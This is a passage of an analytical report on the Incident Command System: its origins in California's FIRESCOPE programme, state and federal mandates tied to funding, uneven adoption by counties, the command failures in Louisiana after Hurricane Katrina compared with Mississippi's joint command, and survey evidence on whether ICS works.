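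Three California state agencies made a weaker commitment in FIRESCOPE's *Statement of Intent*, signed in early 1981. The forestry department, the fire marshal and the Office of Emergency Services agreed that they "may utilize existing personnel and funding" to take part in the programme and train their staff, and that they could ask for more money if the work justified it. The document contains no deadline or penalty. Its main argument is that FIRESCOPE would slow the rise in the cost of fire protection.

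Other services came to ICS because they had a use for it. The San Bernardino County sheriff adapted it for police work in 1984. The Coast Guard had trouble working with state and local agencies after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, and some of its officers went to wildfire courses to learn how firefighters did it. EMSI describes what followed as a grassroots effort until 1996, when the service's commandant required ICS for oil and hazardous materials, and 1998, when the requirement grew to cover all hazards. (EMSI's president, Ron Cantin, was the Coast Guard's first Type 1 incident commander, so the firm is not a neutral witness to how well this went.)

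Even fire departments did not all use the same system. Phoenix had modified ICS for smaller incidents, and its version, known as Fire Command or Fireground Command, had its own followers. According to the minutes of a January 1992 board meeting (FIRESCOPE, 1992), a consortium had persuaded the Fireground Command side to adopt the ICS organisation chart, but the two sides still disagreed about some of the terminology 20 years after the programme began.

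### California ties reimbursement to use

California's legislature wrote the FIRESCOPE programme into state law in 1989, according to *California Fire Siege*, a history of the state's fires and fire policy. A law requiring agencies to use ICS followed the Oakland Hills fire of October 1991, which again exposed poor coordination among emergency services. The governor signed it in January 1993, according to Cal OES (2022), the state's emergency office. An advisory committee with members from every level of government worked on the regulations, which took effect in September 1994 after public hearings.

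The resulting Standardized Emergency Management System combines ICS and multiagency coordination, both as FIRESCOPE developed them, with the state's mutual aid arrangements. Under California's *Government Code section 8607*, "all state agencies shall use" it when several agencies or jurisdictions respond together. A local agency must use it "in order to be eligible for any funding of response-related costs" under disaster assistance programmes. In the California Code of Regulations, *Section 2401 purpose and scope* gave local governments until 1 December 1996 to start using the system and specifies that the costs in question are personnel costs.

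The penalty affects only personnel costs, so local agencies remain eligible for repairs and other costs even if they didn't use the system. A county that ran a flood response its own way could still claim for a broken bridge, but it would risk having to pay its own firefighters' overtime. The law, still in force in August 2026, also leaves each agency's existing role and responsibilities unchanged, as the FIRESCOPE partners had insisted.

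### Directive 5 and the federal condition

The federal requirement followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In February 2003, *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (Bush, 2003) ordered the secretary of homeland security to create a National Incident Management System. The system was to include ICS, multiagency coordination, unified command, training, resource typing and qualifications.

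Bush could instruct federal departments directly, and he ordered that their heads "shall adopt the NIMS within their departments and agencies". The federal government generally cannot order states and counties to carry out a federal programme, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives them. From fiscal year 2005, federal departments were to "make adoption of the NIMS a requirement, to the extent permitted by law", for preparedness assistance. In a companion directive, Bush defined that assistance to include loans, training and technical help as well as grants.

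Legal powers again stayed where they were. The directive preserves the existing powers of federal departments and the military chain of command, and it recognises that state and local authorities normally have initial responsibility for an incident.

The Department of Homeland Security (2004) announced NIMS on 1 March 2004. That September, according to FEMA's *National Incident Management System* page, Secretary Tom Ridge wrote to the governors with the minimum requirements for the coming year. The federal grant guidance, *FY05 Homeland Security Grant Program*, told jurisdictions that did not yet use ICS to "institutionalize the use of ICS" across their whole response system. Their eligibility for money in 2006 would depend on what they did in 2005. This explains why the directive gives 2005 as the starting date, while Jensen (2011), in *Just How Standard is the NIMS Standard?*, describes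 compliance as voluntary in 2005 and compulsory from 2006.

### What a funding condition can and cannot secure

A federal grant officer can check whether a county has passed a resolution adopting NIMS, whether its staff have certificates and whether its emergency plan names the right positions. These things are useful, since a sheriff's deputy who has taken an introductory course at least knows what a staging area is. But the officer can't tell from the paperwork whether the deputy would report to one in an emergency, or whether the sheriff would accept a fire chief as incident commander.

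California's condition is better aimed in this respect because it depends on what an agency did during the emergency, while the federal condition applies to preparedness and a county can meet it years before an emergency. California must also produce an after-action report within 180 days of a declared disaster, which gives it an occasion to check what agencies did.

Governments also report their own compliance, and they can lose funding if they report poor compliance. Jensen and Youngs's *Explaining National Incident Management System (NIMS) Implementation Behavior* compares this to a fox watching the chickens. The threat to withdraw funding is awkward to carry out, because both sides know that cutting off a county that has failed to prepare would leave it even less prepared.

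Malone and Hildebrand (2022), in *Is there coercion in local emergency management policy implementation?*, tried to measure whether the threat of losing federal grants leads local offices to adopt ICS or NIMS. In 2016 they surveyed 3,554 local emergency managers and received 775 replies. Managers whose offices had received at least one of four relevant federal grants were not significantly more likely to report implementing either system. Managers were significantly more likely to report doing so if their offices were active in preparing for terrorism or served larger populations. An earlier study by Hildebrand also found no effect of grants under the Bush administration.

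This is weaker evidence against the condition than it may seem. An office without a grant may comply because it hopes to get one next year, and it would then appear in the survey as complying without any inducement. The models also explained very little of the variation between offices. The result does undermine the simple view that counties follow the rules because they have received a grant.

### Adoption on paper and use in the counties

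Formal adoption is nearly complete. In *Emergency Management in County Government*, a 2019 survey by the National Association of Counties, 95 percent of responding counties had formally endorsed NIMS. Only 397 of about 3,070 counties responded, and those with an active emergency office were probably more likely to respond. The true figure may therefore be below 95 percent, but it is unlikely to be low.

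Jessica Jensen, a researcher at North Dakota State University, studied what counties did with the system after endorsing it. For her small early studies, she interviewed county emergency managers in three states in 2007, and in April 2008 she reached the scene of a tornado within 24 hours to watch responders use NIMS. She found that use of the system varied between counties and within them, where a health department and a fire department might apply it differently.

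*The Current NIMS Implementation Behavior of United States Counties* reports her 2010 survey of a random national sample. Emergency managers from 355 counties in 46 states took part, 37 percent of those she approached. They rated how far their county as a whole intended to implement various parts of NIMS, and how far it actually did. On the rating scale, 0 meant not at all, 1 minimally, 3 with modest modification and 5 as designed.

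The average was 3.59 for intention and 3.24 for actual use. By the managers' own account, the typical county was modifying a national standard five years after the grant guidance called for everyone to adopt it. The spread matters more than the average, because some counties were close to the design while others were doing little more than the minimum. Jensen describes the scores as forming a bell curve, and with a standard deviation of 1.15, about two-thirds of counties would fall between 2.1 and 4.4 for actual use.

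The intention score is the more surprising of the two. Jensen had expected counties at least to intend to comply fully, if only for the money, but many did not want the system as designed.

How much harm this does depends on what the counties changed, which the survey did not cover. ICS is supposed to be flexible, and a county of 5,000 people may change nothing important by never appointing a finance chief, but a county that keeps its own radio codes affects its neighbours. Jensen also asked whether one county's modifications would be compatible with another's when both were working on the same disaster.

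Jensen and Youngs found that the best predictor of differences between the counties was how people there perceived the policy: whether it addressed a real problem, had clear goals, and came with training, time and credible incentives. The next best was whether they liked it and felt motivated to use it, followed by whether the county had enough staff. Relations between the local organisations also mattered for actual use. These factors accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in intention and 43 percent in use. Being rural, the amount of federal preparedness money, the number of recent disasters and whether the manager worked full time made no significant difference.

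In each county, one manager reported both the explanatory factors and the outcome, which is a serious weakness. A manager who thinks well of NIMS may rate its goals as clear, the county as enthusiastic and the implementation as faithful. Jensen and Youngs acknowledge that nobody had checked the managers' perceptions against what happened in the counties. They also combined incentives with clarity, training and time in a single index, so their result cannot show how much the money contributed.

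Still, the survey gives a good idea of who had to carry out the mandate. In 42 percent of the counties, the emergency manager was the programme's only employee. Just over half of the managers also had other county jobs, such as coroner or animal control officer. Most of the counties relied mainly on volunteers to fight fires. The FIRESCOPE partners had been large professional fire services with enough staff to serve on committees, and even they had needed advisers at their fires.

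### Certificates

The difference between adopting NIMS on paper and using it is easiest to see in training, because most individual responders have a certificate as their evidence of adoption. In *Missing the mark*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Seibel (2016) asked whether the courses taught people to use ICS. Seibel, an assistant fire chief in Kentucky, had noticed that first responders were often confused about which parts of ICS to set up early in an incident and where they fitted in.

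He traced much of the confusion to how people learned ICS. He argued that adults learn new ways of working largely by practising them with colleagues and a teacher who can correct them, and that the standard online courses offered neither. He wrote that meeting the commitment to ICS takes more than "achieving a certificate and NIMS compliance on paper", and recommended live instructors, work with other students and better measures of whether people used the system after training.

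Seibel asked "why" repeatedly until he reached a likely root cause. He didn't test one type of course against another, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. It fits the Pacoima Fire, where responders got a hurried introduction to ICS on arrival and soon went back to what they knew. Seibel also argued that nobody could fairly judge ICS until people had learned it and were using it properly, so a county that called the system unsuitable in the surveys may never have seen it done well.

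### Adaptation abroad

In the 1980s, Australia's fire and land management agencies adapted the American wildfire version into the Australasian Inter-Service Incident Management System, which they began using in the early 1990s. It is close enough to the original that the two countries exchange incident management teams in bad fire years. The most visible change is that Australians say "incident control" where Americans say "incident command". The change has a purpose, although EMSI treats it as a matter of wording. In Australian usage, an agency commands its own people, while control means directing the response across agencies. A police officer can therefore accept a fire service controller without seeming to join the fire service.

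New Zealand's emergency services agreed in 1998 on their own adaptation of ICS, the Coordinated Incident Management System, which also has a controller in charge. In Canada, British Columbia introduced ICS in the mid-1990s. The national wildfire centre issued a Canadian version in 2002, and other services then adopted it.

The Australian and New Zealand cases show that services in other countries wanted the design even without US federal money, and that they felt free to change the word most likely to cause offence. None of this shows that agreement produces better compliance than a mandate. Australian governments later wrote the system into legislation and policy, and fire and land agencies remained its main users.

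### NIMS in 2026

The federal requirement has survived several administrations. Malone and Hildebrand confirmed that NIMS was still a condition of federal preparedness grants in May 2021. In January 2025, when FEMA's future was in doubt, President Trump set up a council to review the agency, and even that council wanted to keep the NIMS standards.

A recommendation to keep the standards leaves open who will pay to teach them. Conditions on federal grants also weaken as the grants shrink, because a county that expects no grant has nothing to lose by ignoring the conditions. California would be less affected because its requirement is based on state law and state reimbursement. The wildfire agencies adopted ICS about 20 years before any federal grant depended on it and would presumably keep using it.

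### How far "imposed" is the right word

The structure was imposed on federal departments, since the president ordered them to adopt NIMS. It was only partly imposed on states and counties. They could refuse the federal money tied to adoption, and many took it but changed the system to suit themselves. The seven FIRESCOPE partners negotiated the structure and agreed to it, although they did so with federal research money and left some of the hardest questions open.

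The mandate required other professions, such as police, public health and public works, to use a system that the fire services had developed for themselves. Those professions had never sat on the committees that designed it. Jensen and Youngs suggest that the government should have spent time and money winning the counties over before it issued the mandate. FIRESCOPE had spent most of a decade doing that with seven agencies that already wanted to cooperate.

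| Process | Began | Common rules ready | Formal adoption or duty | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRESCOPE partners | 1972 | 1976 | 1978–1980 | ICS fully in use by 1982 |
| California state system | 1991, after the Oakland Hills fire | 1994 | 1996 for local governments seeking reimbursement | Still required in 2026 |
| Federal mandate | 2003 | 2004 | 2005–2006 | Average county using a modified version in 2010 |

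Negotiation took six to eight years to reach formal adoption, and the federal mandate took about three. The difference in time to actual use was smaller or nonexistent. The partners needed ten years to get ICS fully into service, and seven years after Directive 5 the average county still fell some way short of the design. The mandate also had an advantage, because Ridge's department started with a system that firefighters had been testing and correcting since the 1970s. Adoption would have taken much longer than three years if the department had needed to invent a system and get the professions to accept the terms.

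## How did the system hold up in Hurricane Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, when few of the people who were supposed to use NIMS had had time to learn it. Federal departments had until October 2005 to comply in full, and states until October 2006. In Louisiana, state and federal officials took 16 days to produce a joint incident action plan. In Mississippi, the officials who ran the joint command said it was working within about three days.

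### Several days' warning and a four-month-old plan

Forecasters saw the storm coming, and by Friday 26 August the governors of Louisiana and Mississippi had declared emergencies. On Sunday morning Mayor Ray Nagin ordered everyone to leave New Orleans. Many who stayed went to the Superdome, a stadium that served as a refuge of last resort. Katrina came ashore just after six on Monday morning. Its surge of seawater flooded towns on the Mississippi coast, and the levees, or embankments, that protect New Orleans from flooding began to give way. By Moynihan's timeline, the White House did not learn of the flooding until early on Tuesday, and buses to empty the Superdome did not arrive until Thursday. Some people were still stranded on highways a week after landfall. More than 1,500 people died.

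NIMS set out how responders should organise themselves, and a companion document, the National Response Plan, assigned roles to federal agencies. The plan ran to more than 400 pages and took full effect on 14 April 2005. *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of the 2006 report on the storm by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes how little anyone had done to teach the plan. The federal office responsible for training people in NIMS and the plan had seven staff and relied mostly on online courses, some of which took 15 or 20 minutes.

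Only one large exercise used the new rules before the storm. In April 2005, responders in New Jersey and Connecticut practised for simultaneous attacks with plague, mustard gas and explosives. In a quick review that May, the Department of Homeland Security noted confusion at all levels about who was responsible for what. The department's inspector general later found "a fundamental lack of understanding" of both NIMS and the plan. The department therefore had three months' notice of the problem, but the Senate committee found little sign that the department had acted.

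The federal government normally waits for a state to ask for help, but the plan also had an annex that let it send help in a catastrophe without a request. A supplement listed, hour by hour, what each agency would send. It was 99 percent complete in late 2004, according to the official in charge of it, and then stalled because the Department of Defense objected to an agreement on reimbursing medical costs. The departments signed that agreement around 6 September 2005, eight days after landfall. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, never activated the annex, and his department later argued that it was meant for disasters that came without warning.

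### Sixteen days to a joint plan in Louisiana

The two people who should have led Louisiana's unified command both worked at the state emergency operations centre in Baton Rouge. William Lokey of FEMA was the Federal Coordinating Officer, whom the president appoints to lead federal help in a state after declaring a disaster. Colonel Jeff Smith, deputy director of Louisiana's emergency management office, was the state's coordinating officer. Yet the inspector general found that they set no joint priorities until 11 September and had no joint incident action plan until 14 September. ICS calls for a new plan every 12 or 24 hours.

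Part of the trouble was a lack of space and people. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a select committee of the House of Representatives, says about 200 people were in a main room built for about 50. FEMA and state officials held staff meetings in the hallways. A FEMA official told the committee that the state office had about 40 trained full-time staff, or 20 for each 12-hour shift. National Guard soldiers, part-time troops under the governor's command, filled many of the gaps but had no training in emergency management.

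FEMA was short of people too. Lokey said only about half of a 25-member federal team had reached Baton Rouge before the storm, and the planning chief, whose job was to write the daily plan, arrived after it. FEMA normally opens a joint field office, where state and federal staff work together, within three days of a disaster, but after Katrina it took 12.

Many state staff did not know ICS. On 30 and 31 August, while New Orleans was under water, a consultant taught it at the operations centre. Scott Wells, Lokey's deputy, told the Senate committee that "if we can't do ICS, we cannot manage disasters", but he thought it ridiculous to teach unified command at that point and said the lessons added to the confusion.

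The Senate committee called the lack of training perhaps the most significant reason for the failure. It attributed that lack mainly to the state, since Lokey and Wells seemed to know the doctrine well. The White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), was harder on the federal side and found that federal staff sent to the region often lacked even a basic understanding of ICS. Both findings can be true, because a few well-trained leaders can't run a unified command if the people around them don't understand how it works.

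Smith rejected much of the criticism. Michael Brown, the director of FEMA, said he could not work out who was in charge at the operations centre. Smith called this "just plain bull" and said Brown only had to find Lokey, because Smith was standing next to him. Lokey agreed that he and Smith had worked closely together. House investigators also listened to recordings of the centre's pre-landfall conference calls with Louisiana's parishes (counties), and found that the calls were orderly and Smith was clearly in charge.

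The parishes lost their communications after the conference call on Monday morning, and the next call was on 9 September, 11 days later. The centre therefore had little idea what the parishes needed. Many parishes had also lost their own command centres. New Orleans abandoned its operations centre when City Hall flooded. Flooding also forced the police out of their headquarters and the Louisiana National Guard out of its barracks. The Guard set up again in a parking structure at the Superdome. Neighbouring Jefferson Parish kept its centre running to some extent because it was on the upper floors of an old concrete incinerator.

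### Too many people in charge

Several officials could reasonably claim to lead some part of the response in Louisiana, and none of them had authority over all the others:

| Official | Powers |
|---|---|
| Governor Kathleen Blanco | Led the state's response and controlled the Louisiana National Guard |
| Mayor Ray Nagin | Led the city's response and ordered its evacuation |
| William Lokey, Federal Coordinating Officer | Could spend federal money and give tasks to federal agencies, but not direct the state |
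| Michael Brown, then Vice Admiral Thad Allen, Principal Federal Official | Represented Chertoff and coordinated federal agencies, but could not direct them |
| General Honoré, Joint Task Force Katrina | Commanded the active-duty federal troops |

The National Response Plan had created the post of Principal Federal Official and called its holder the lead federal official, but did not let him direct anyone. Chertoff appointed Brown to the post the day after landfall. The plan required Brown to give up his other duties and complete special training, but he stayed on as head of FEMA and had never taken the training. Allen, of the Coast Guard, replaced him in September and began directing operations from New Orleans, separately from Lokey and Smith. Honoré worked from a ship docked in the city and took requests directly from the parishes.

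Smith counted three separate federal commands, and the House committee found ample evidence to support him. Lokey admitted that he was not in charge of all federal operations in the field, and he also praised Honoré for getting things moving. Requests were supposed to go from parish to state to FEMA to the military, but that process had broken down by then, and a general who insisted on following it might have done less good.

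Because requests went through separate channels, nobody could see all of them. The head of the Louisiana National Guard, Major General Bennett Landreneau, asked other states, the National Guard Bureau in Washington and Honoré for troops, but did not go through FEMA. "People down there were asking everybody for everything," Lokey told the Senate committee, and he expected the records to show much duplication and many gaps. California's fire agencies had much the same problem in 1970.

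The evacuation of the Superdome is the clearest case of harm. On Tuesday night a FEMA official, Phil Parr, and a Guard officer planned to empty the stadium by helicopter, which they thought would take 30 hours. Early on Wednesday, Landreneau told the Guard to stop planning because Honoré would take over. Parr said this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. He was defending his own plan, and nobody carried it out, so we can't know whether 30 hours was realistic. But two groups did plan the same evacuation, and the second began without FEMA's knowledge.

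People at the stadium could not agree on who commanded there either. Guard officers said they were supporting the police, while the senior police officer said the police were supporting the Guard. Wells arrived on Wednesday and found nobody collecting requests, ranking them or passing them on. Helicopters and boats were leaving rescued people at a highway interchange called the Cloverleaf, where the crowd reached 6,000 or 7,000. Two state police officials there could not say who was in charge or which agency had set up the medical post. At the Convention Center, which Nagin had opened as another refuge, no agency tried to establish command until Friday.

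The Cloverleaf also helps to settle an argument about whether the rescues needed a joint command. Wells complained that senior Coast Guard officers refused to run joint search and rescue operations with FEMA and the state. The captain in charge of Coast Guard air operations replied that the National Guard and the Coast Guard had coordinated well enough, and that two commands were a good way to divide the work. He may have been right about lifting people off roofs, but under separate commands nobody was responsible for handing over the people they rescued. The House committee accepted that the crews saved lives, but found little coordination of where people went next, so some spent days on high ground without food or water.

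Federal officials also tried to put the Guard and the active-duty troops under one command. Blanco refused, and the House committee blamed the divided command for delaying the arrival of federal troops. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defence, called the arrangement "workable, but not unified". Five years later Tom Davis, who had led the House inquiry, told Federal News Network that most of the problems came from the lack of a chain of command. He said the mayor, the governor and the White House were talking to each other, but no one was in charge.

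### The joint command in Mississippi

The fullest account of the other command comes from Carwile (2006), in *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi*. William Carwile, a retired army colonel, was the Federal Coordinating Officer there until 21 September, so he is describing his own work. He lists four conditions for membership of a unified command:

- Authority: members have legal power over resources that the response needs.
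- Co-location: they work in the same place and meet regularly.
- Parity: they hold roughly equal rank, so that nobody dominates.
- Common understanding: they have training and experience in ICS and in their own positions.

Carwile's main partner was Robert Latham, director of the Mississippi Emergency Management Agency, whom the governor had authorised to act for him. The third member at first was Latham's deputy. They began working together in Jackson, the state capital, before landfall. After the storm, Carwile and Latham set up in the car park of a county operations centre on the coast, while their deputies stayed in Jackson with most of the staff and handled requests from across the state. The head of the state's National Guard and its commissioner of public safety joined later, because the response depended on their people and equipment.

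The command ran the usual ICS planning cycle once a day, with a strategy meeting in the morning, then a meeting of the operations and logistics staff, and a planning meeting in the afternoon. When a county asked for something, the operations staff looked for the best source, which might be the state, another state, a charity or a federal agency, and the request was tracked on the assignment form.

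Carwile and Latham also gave every section two chiefs, one from the state and one from FEMA, instead of the usual one. State and FEMA officials shared leadership of the regional branches and the divisions below them in the same way, and the joint division supervisors worked beside the county emergency managers. These Mississippi supervisors had authority to direct state and federal resources, unlike the liaison officers FEMA had sent to some Florida counties the year before, who could only advise.

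This was less clear than having one boss, since a crew could now receive two sets of orders. Carwile wrote that the joint branch directors and division supervisors worked "extremely well", but he doesn't describe a case in which a pair disagreed. The pairing helped because a county official with no working phone could take a request to someone in the same building who could act on it.

The pairing needed many more leaders than FEMA had, so Carwile borrowed them from agencies such as the US Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management. Staff at these fire agencies often learned ICS in their normal jobs, and the agencies were still supplying the people who knew how to run it more than 30 years after the California fires.

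### How far other evidence supports Carwile

The House and Senate committees both agreed that Mississippi had done better with ICS, but their evidence came largely from the people in charge. The House committee cited Carwile's testimony, and the Senate committee relied on Carwile and Latham. Carwile said he had "absolutely not" had enough qualified staff, and that his teams had been reported as ready when he did not think they were. Latham thought most federal agencies did not understand NIMS at all. Both men admitted, against their own interest, to two or three days of chaos, during which poor communications kept the emergency agency, the Guard and the public safety department from working as one command.

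The evidence about training is better because it does not depend on anyone's view of how the response went. The pre-landfall chapter of *A Failure of Initiative* reports that Latham, his senior staff and most of the state's county emergency directors took courses in NIMS and ICS in the summer of 2005. More than 1,200 first responders had already received NIMS training by early that year. The state had also used federal grants to increase the number of counties with active emergency programmes from 43 of 82 in 2000 to 79. Before the storm, the Guard placed a squad of military police and engineers, with five trucks, at each of the three coastal operations centres.

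Conditions for survivors were still often bad. The Senate committee reported in *Emergency Management*, its chapter on Mississippi, that some shelters lacked running water, electricity or enough food. Police officers in Gulfport described shortages that lasted for the first two weeks. Food and water had reached one coastal county, but the Red Cross did not deliver them to the shelters because it barred staff and volunteers from driving at night during a disaster. The Gulfport police took over the deliveries.

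Carwile blamed the shortages on damaged roads and on FEMA's failure to deliver what the state had ordered. He argued that the joint command handled the requests well and would have looked like a success if the supplies had come. That is a fair defence, since planning can't make up for missing supplies. But it also means a response can follow ICS closely and still leave people hungry, which makes it hard to judge the system by how the survivors fared.

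### Churches, volunteers and agencies that just turned up

ICS has a place for anyone who checks in and takes an assignment, but after Katrina a lot of help came from people who did neither. In Mississippi, churches and other local groups opened shelters, and officials told the Senate committee that these were "pretty much on their own" for staff and supplies. A state official estimated that the Red Cross had approved 60 to 70 percent of the shelters. Local governments and independent groups ran the rest.

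Such groups could shelter people near home who would not travel far, but they had no reliable way to tell the joint command that they were running out of water. Moynihan found that commanders in a crisis often do not know or trust these newcomers and lack the time to find out what they can do. The official reports contain little evidence about how well the church shelters worked, partly because the investigators mostly interviewed officials.

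State officials in Baton Rouge complained of "freelancing" by federal, state and local agencies, whose staff turned up at the operations centre without telling FEMA or the state and did not know what to do when they got there. Politicians and celebrities also came, with camera crews. The parishes had a similar complaint about FEMA. On the 9 September call, one official said that new FEMA people kept arriving and making promises that the others knew nothing about.

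A church with a spare hall probably lacked a contact who could connect it to the supply system. Federal agencies had less excuse, since their heads had signed the National Response Plan.

### What the two states can and cannot show

It is tempting to treat the two states as an experiment, with one storm, one set of national rules and different amounts of training. They differed in other ways that mattered at least as much:

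| | Louisiana | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| State and FEMA planning before landfall | Jointly planned only the distribution of supplies, according to Wells | Leaders worked together from Saturday, with FEMA staff in three coastal counties |
| State staff and ICS | Basic lessons after landfall | Leaders and most county directors trained that summer |
| Danger after the storm passed | A flooded city with many people trapped | Severe damage, but no continuing flood on that scale |
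| Federal commands | Three | In practice one, until 21 September |
| Large active-duty force | Yes | No |
| Joint command in place | Mid-September at the earliest | Two to three days after landfall |

The biggest difference between Mississippi and Louisiana was the flood. Mississippi's commanders could start organising relief on Tuesday, while Louisiana's still had tens of thousands of people to rescue and move. Mississippi also never had to settle the hardest question of command. Joint Task Force Katrina did not send its troops there, and Carwile complained that Allen had given the state none of his attention. That may have been lucky for Mississippi, because when Allen took over as Federal Coordinating Officer for all three affected states, Carwile's authority became uncertain and the command no longer met Carwile's conditions of authority and co-location.

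Alabama, the third state, had the least damage and the fewest problems with command. Its operations centre kept working, and its software recorded a police request for rescue vehicles as complete in a little over an hour. Alabama coordinated best and flooded Louisiana worst, as one would expect if damage alone decided how well a state coordinated.

Personal relationships are another possible explanation. Latham said he and Carwile were "joined at the hip" from the Saturday before landfall. Carwile used the same phrase about his partner in Florida, where he was the federal coordinator for four hurricanes in 2004. He thought the Florida response also went well, although it lacked the full ICS structure. Perhaps the two successes owed as much to Carwile's way of working as to the system. His four conditions come from responses he helped to lead, and he declined to analyse Louisiana, so he did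 not test them against a failure.

Still, the flood cannot explain differences that existed before it. Mississippi's officials had learned ICS and begun planning with FEMA by the time the storm arrived. In Louisiana, according to Wells, state officials were preoccupied with the evacuation and took no part in FEMA's hurried plans for search and rescue, medical evacuation or shelter. (Evacuating New Orleans was a reasonable thing to be preoccupied with.)

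The loss of local command centres does not fully explain the contrast either. Two Mississippi counties also lost theirs, and the storm wrecked every public building in the town of Waveland. Most phones in the state were dead, so officials relied on satellite phones and radios. Carwile and Latham responded by moving to the coast and putting people with authority into the counties. That would have been much harder in a flooded city, but many of Louisiana's other parishes were not under water for two weeks, and a trained staff might have done something similar there.

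Training and joint planning therefore probably helped Mississippi form a command sooner, but the two states differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much sooner.

### Was ICS unused, or unsuited?

One view is that ICS was never tested in Louisiana. State staff were still learning the basics after landfall, requests bypassed the command, and the first joint plan came in the third week. Most officials took this view, which calls for more training and stricter use of the system. The Senate committee treated ICS as sound and asked for better preparation. Villa, in *Law and Lawyers in the Incident Command System* (2013), counts the failures of 11 September and Katrina among the reasons use of ICS then grew.

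Many agencies in New Orleans did use ICS, but only for themselves, without the unified command that was supposed to connect them. For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) brought together 11 experienced incident managers to discuss why the same problems recur in disasters. A fire chief who had worked on the Katrina response told them that "you couldn't go two blocks without running into somebody's incident command post". The posts did not coordinate. The chief said everyone assumed that they would eventually become part of something larger, but nobody knew how to make that happen.

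The opposing view is that ICS does not suit a catastrophe, because it starts with the first local responders and builds up from them. In New Orleans the police, the city's emergency managers and the Guard had all lost their headquarters. Carwile told the Senate committee that it is very difficult "to build from the bottom up if there is no bottom". Allen thought an event this large needed a separate plan. The Senate committee accepted part of this argument. In its full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, it expected the federal government to take a larger role in a catastrophe than in an ordinary disaster, because state and local resources run out almost at once.

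The response in Mississippi gives some support to both sides. Trained people got ICS working in counties the storm had wrecked, which suggests that it can work in a catastrophe. But they built it from the state capital down and doubled the chiefs at every level, and Carwile concluded that "pure" ICS needs substantial changes for large disasters.

The dates in Louisiana also complicate the case for training. Conference calls with the parishes resumed on 9 September, and the joint field office opened on about 10 September. Joint priorities followed on 11 September and the plan on 14 September. This order suggests that Lokey and Smith were held up at least partly by the lack of phones and a place to work, which no ICS course would have supplied. The evidence is only a sequence of dates, though, and the state had also had almost two weeks of practice by then. Still, the claim that ICS would have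 worked in Louisiana if people had used it needs an account of how they could have done so without hearing from the parishes. A catastrophe will usually destroy communications, so a system meant for catastrophes has to work without them for a while.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with the storm's force. Before August, the government could have trained more people, finished the catastrophe supplement and decided what a Principal Federal Official was for. Training would not have settled the dispute over the troops, because Blanco and the federal government each had lawful control of some of the soldiers, and under unified command neither had the final say. Carwile advised agreeing on the relationship between the Guard and federal forces before any troops deploy, and practising it in exercises. He also wanted each state in a multi-state disaster to keep its own federal coordinator,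 with a body above them, perhaps modelled on area command, to settle competing claims on resources.

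## How good is the evidence that the system improves emergency response?

Most people who have run large fires with ICS think it works well. But nobody has shown, by comparing similar emergencies with and without it, that it saves lives, property or money. The evidence comes from surveys of users, case studies and official reviews, which are more useful for identifying where the system has problems than for measuring how much it helps.

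### What veteran commanders value

In 1999, Cole searched more than 50 articles, monographs and student papers and found no comprehensive evaluation of ICS. He decided to start one by asking the people who knew the system best. He e-mailed a questionnaire to 206 current and recent senior staff members of the 17 standing teams that took over California's most complex emergencies, and 122 replied. On average, the respondents had spent 26.6 years in the fire service and 17.7 years using ICS, and had worked on 14 or 15 incidents that lasted at least three operational periods.

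They rated 16 features of ICS from 1 (greatest weakness) to 10 (greatest strength). The predefined hierarchy scored highest, at 8.80, followed by uniform terminology at 8.73. The modular structure, the incident action plan and the span of control also scored above 8.4. Integrating non-fire agencies, such as police and public works, scored 6.84, and integrating non-government bodies, such as charities and businesses, scored 6.27. Agreement on who has the authority to change the rules of ICS scored lowest, at 6.23.

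Every average was above 5.5, the middle of the scale, and Cole concluded that the veterans saw no outright weaknesses. But they disagreed more about some features than others. Cole gives a standard error of 0.105 for the hierarchy and 0.231 for the authority to change the rules. Multiplying these by the square root of the sample size, 122, gives standard deviations of about 1.2 and 2.6 points. Almost everyone liked the hierarchy, but a fair number of commanders probably rated the authority to change the rules below the middle of the scale.

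A survey like this is good evidence of which parts of ICS its users find most helpful. The respondents had used those parts on fires, floods and earthquakes, and had little reason to be biased toward the hierarchy over, for example, the communications plan, which scored 7.73. The survey is much weaker evidence that ICS improves the results of a response. Cole asked about features of the system, not whether it made fires smaller or losses lower. The average respondent had worked in the fire service for about nine years before using ICS, so many could have compared it with what came before, but Cole did not ask them to.

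The choice of respondents also favoured the system. People join these teams only after years of successful ICS assignments, and anyone who found ICS unworkable would probably have dropped out long before. Some respondents had helped to design the system. Cole, who had served on such a team himself, acknowledged that readers might see a Californian or wildfire bias in the results. The commanders also rated how well police and charities fitted into the structure, which the police and charities might have rated differently.

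Later surveys found a similar contrast between the structure and the links between the people and agencies using it. *Emergency incident management* reports 579 questionnaire replies from fire and emergency staff at 24 agencies in Australia and New Zealand. They were highly satisfied with the organisation and reporting lines, but less happy with communication. *Examining the utility of ICS*, a study from inside California's forestry department, now called CAL FIRE, starts from the problem that the department's officers often share command with organisations that seem uncomfortable using ICS.

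### What the critics found

Disaster researchers had been more sceptical for some time. According to Chang's doctoral dissertation, *An Analysis of the Incident Command System* (2015), Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes (1990) drew on eight disasters and on interviews with local responders from different backgrounds. They thought ICS gave too much weight to fire departments. Many private organisations and some public ones would not accept being placed under a fire officer, even on paper.

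Cole summarises their other complaints. Relief agencies and volunteers fitted badly into the system. Departments meant very different things by ICS, and for some it meant only that somebody was "in charge". Information was lost when the commander changed. And because ICS was developed for spreading wildfires, it could bring too many people and vehicles to a disaster in a small area, although they gave no specific examples of this.

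Each complaint corresponds to one of the features that Cole's veterans rated ten years later:

| Complaint by Wenger and colleagues | Closest feature in Cole's survey | Average rating | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of commander lose information | Transition of authority | 7.50 | 11 |
| Too many responders converge on the site | Resource mobilisation | 7.27 | 12 |
| Fire departments leave little room for other agencies | Integration of non-fire agencies | 6.84 | 13 |
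| Departments use ICS in different ways | Consistency of implementation | 6.61 | 14 |
| Relief agencies and volunteers fit in badly | Integration of non-government bodies | 6.27 | 15 |

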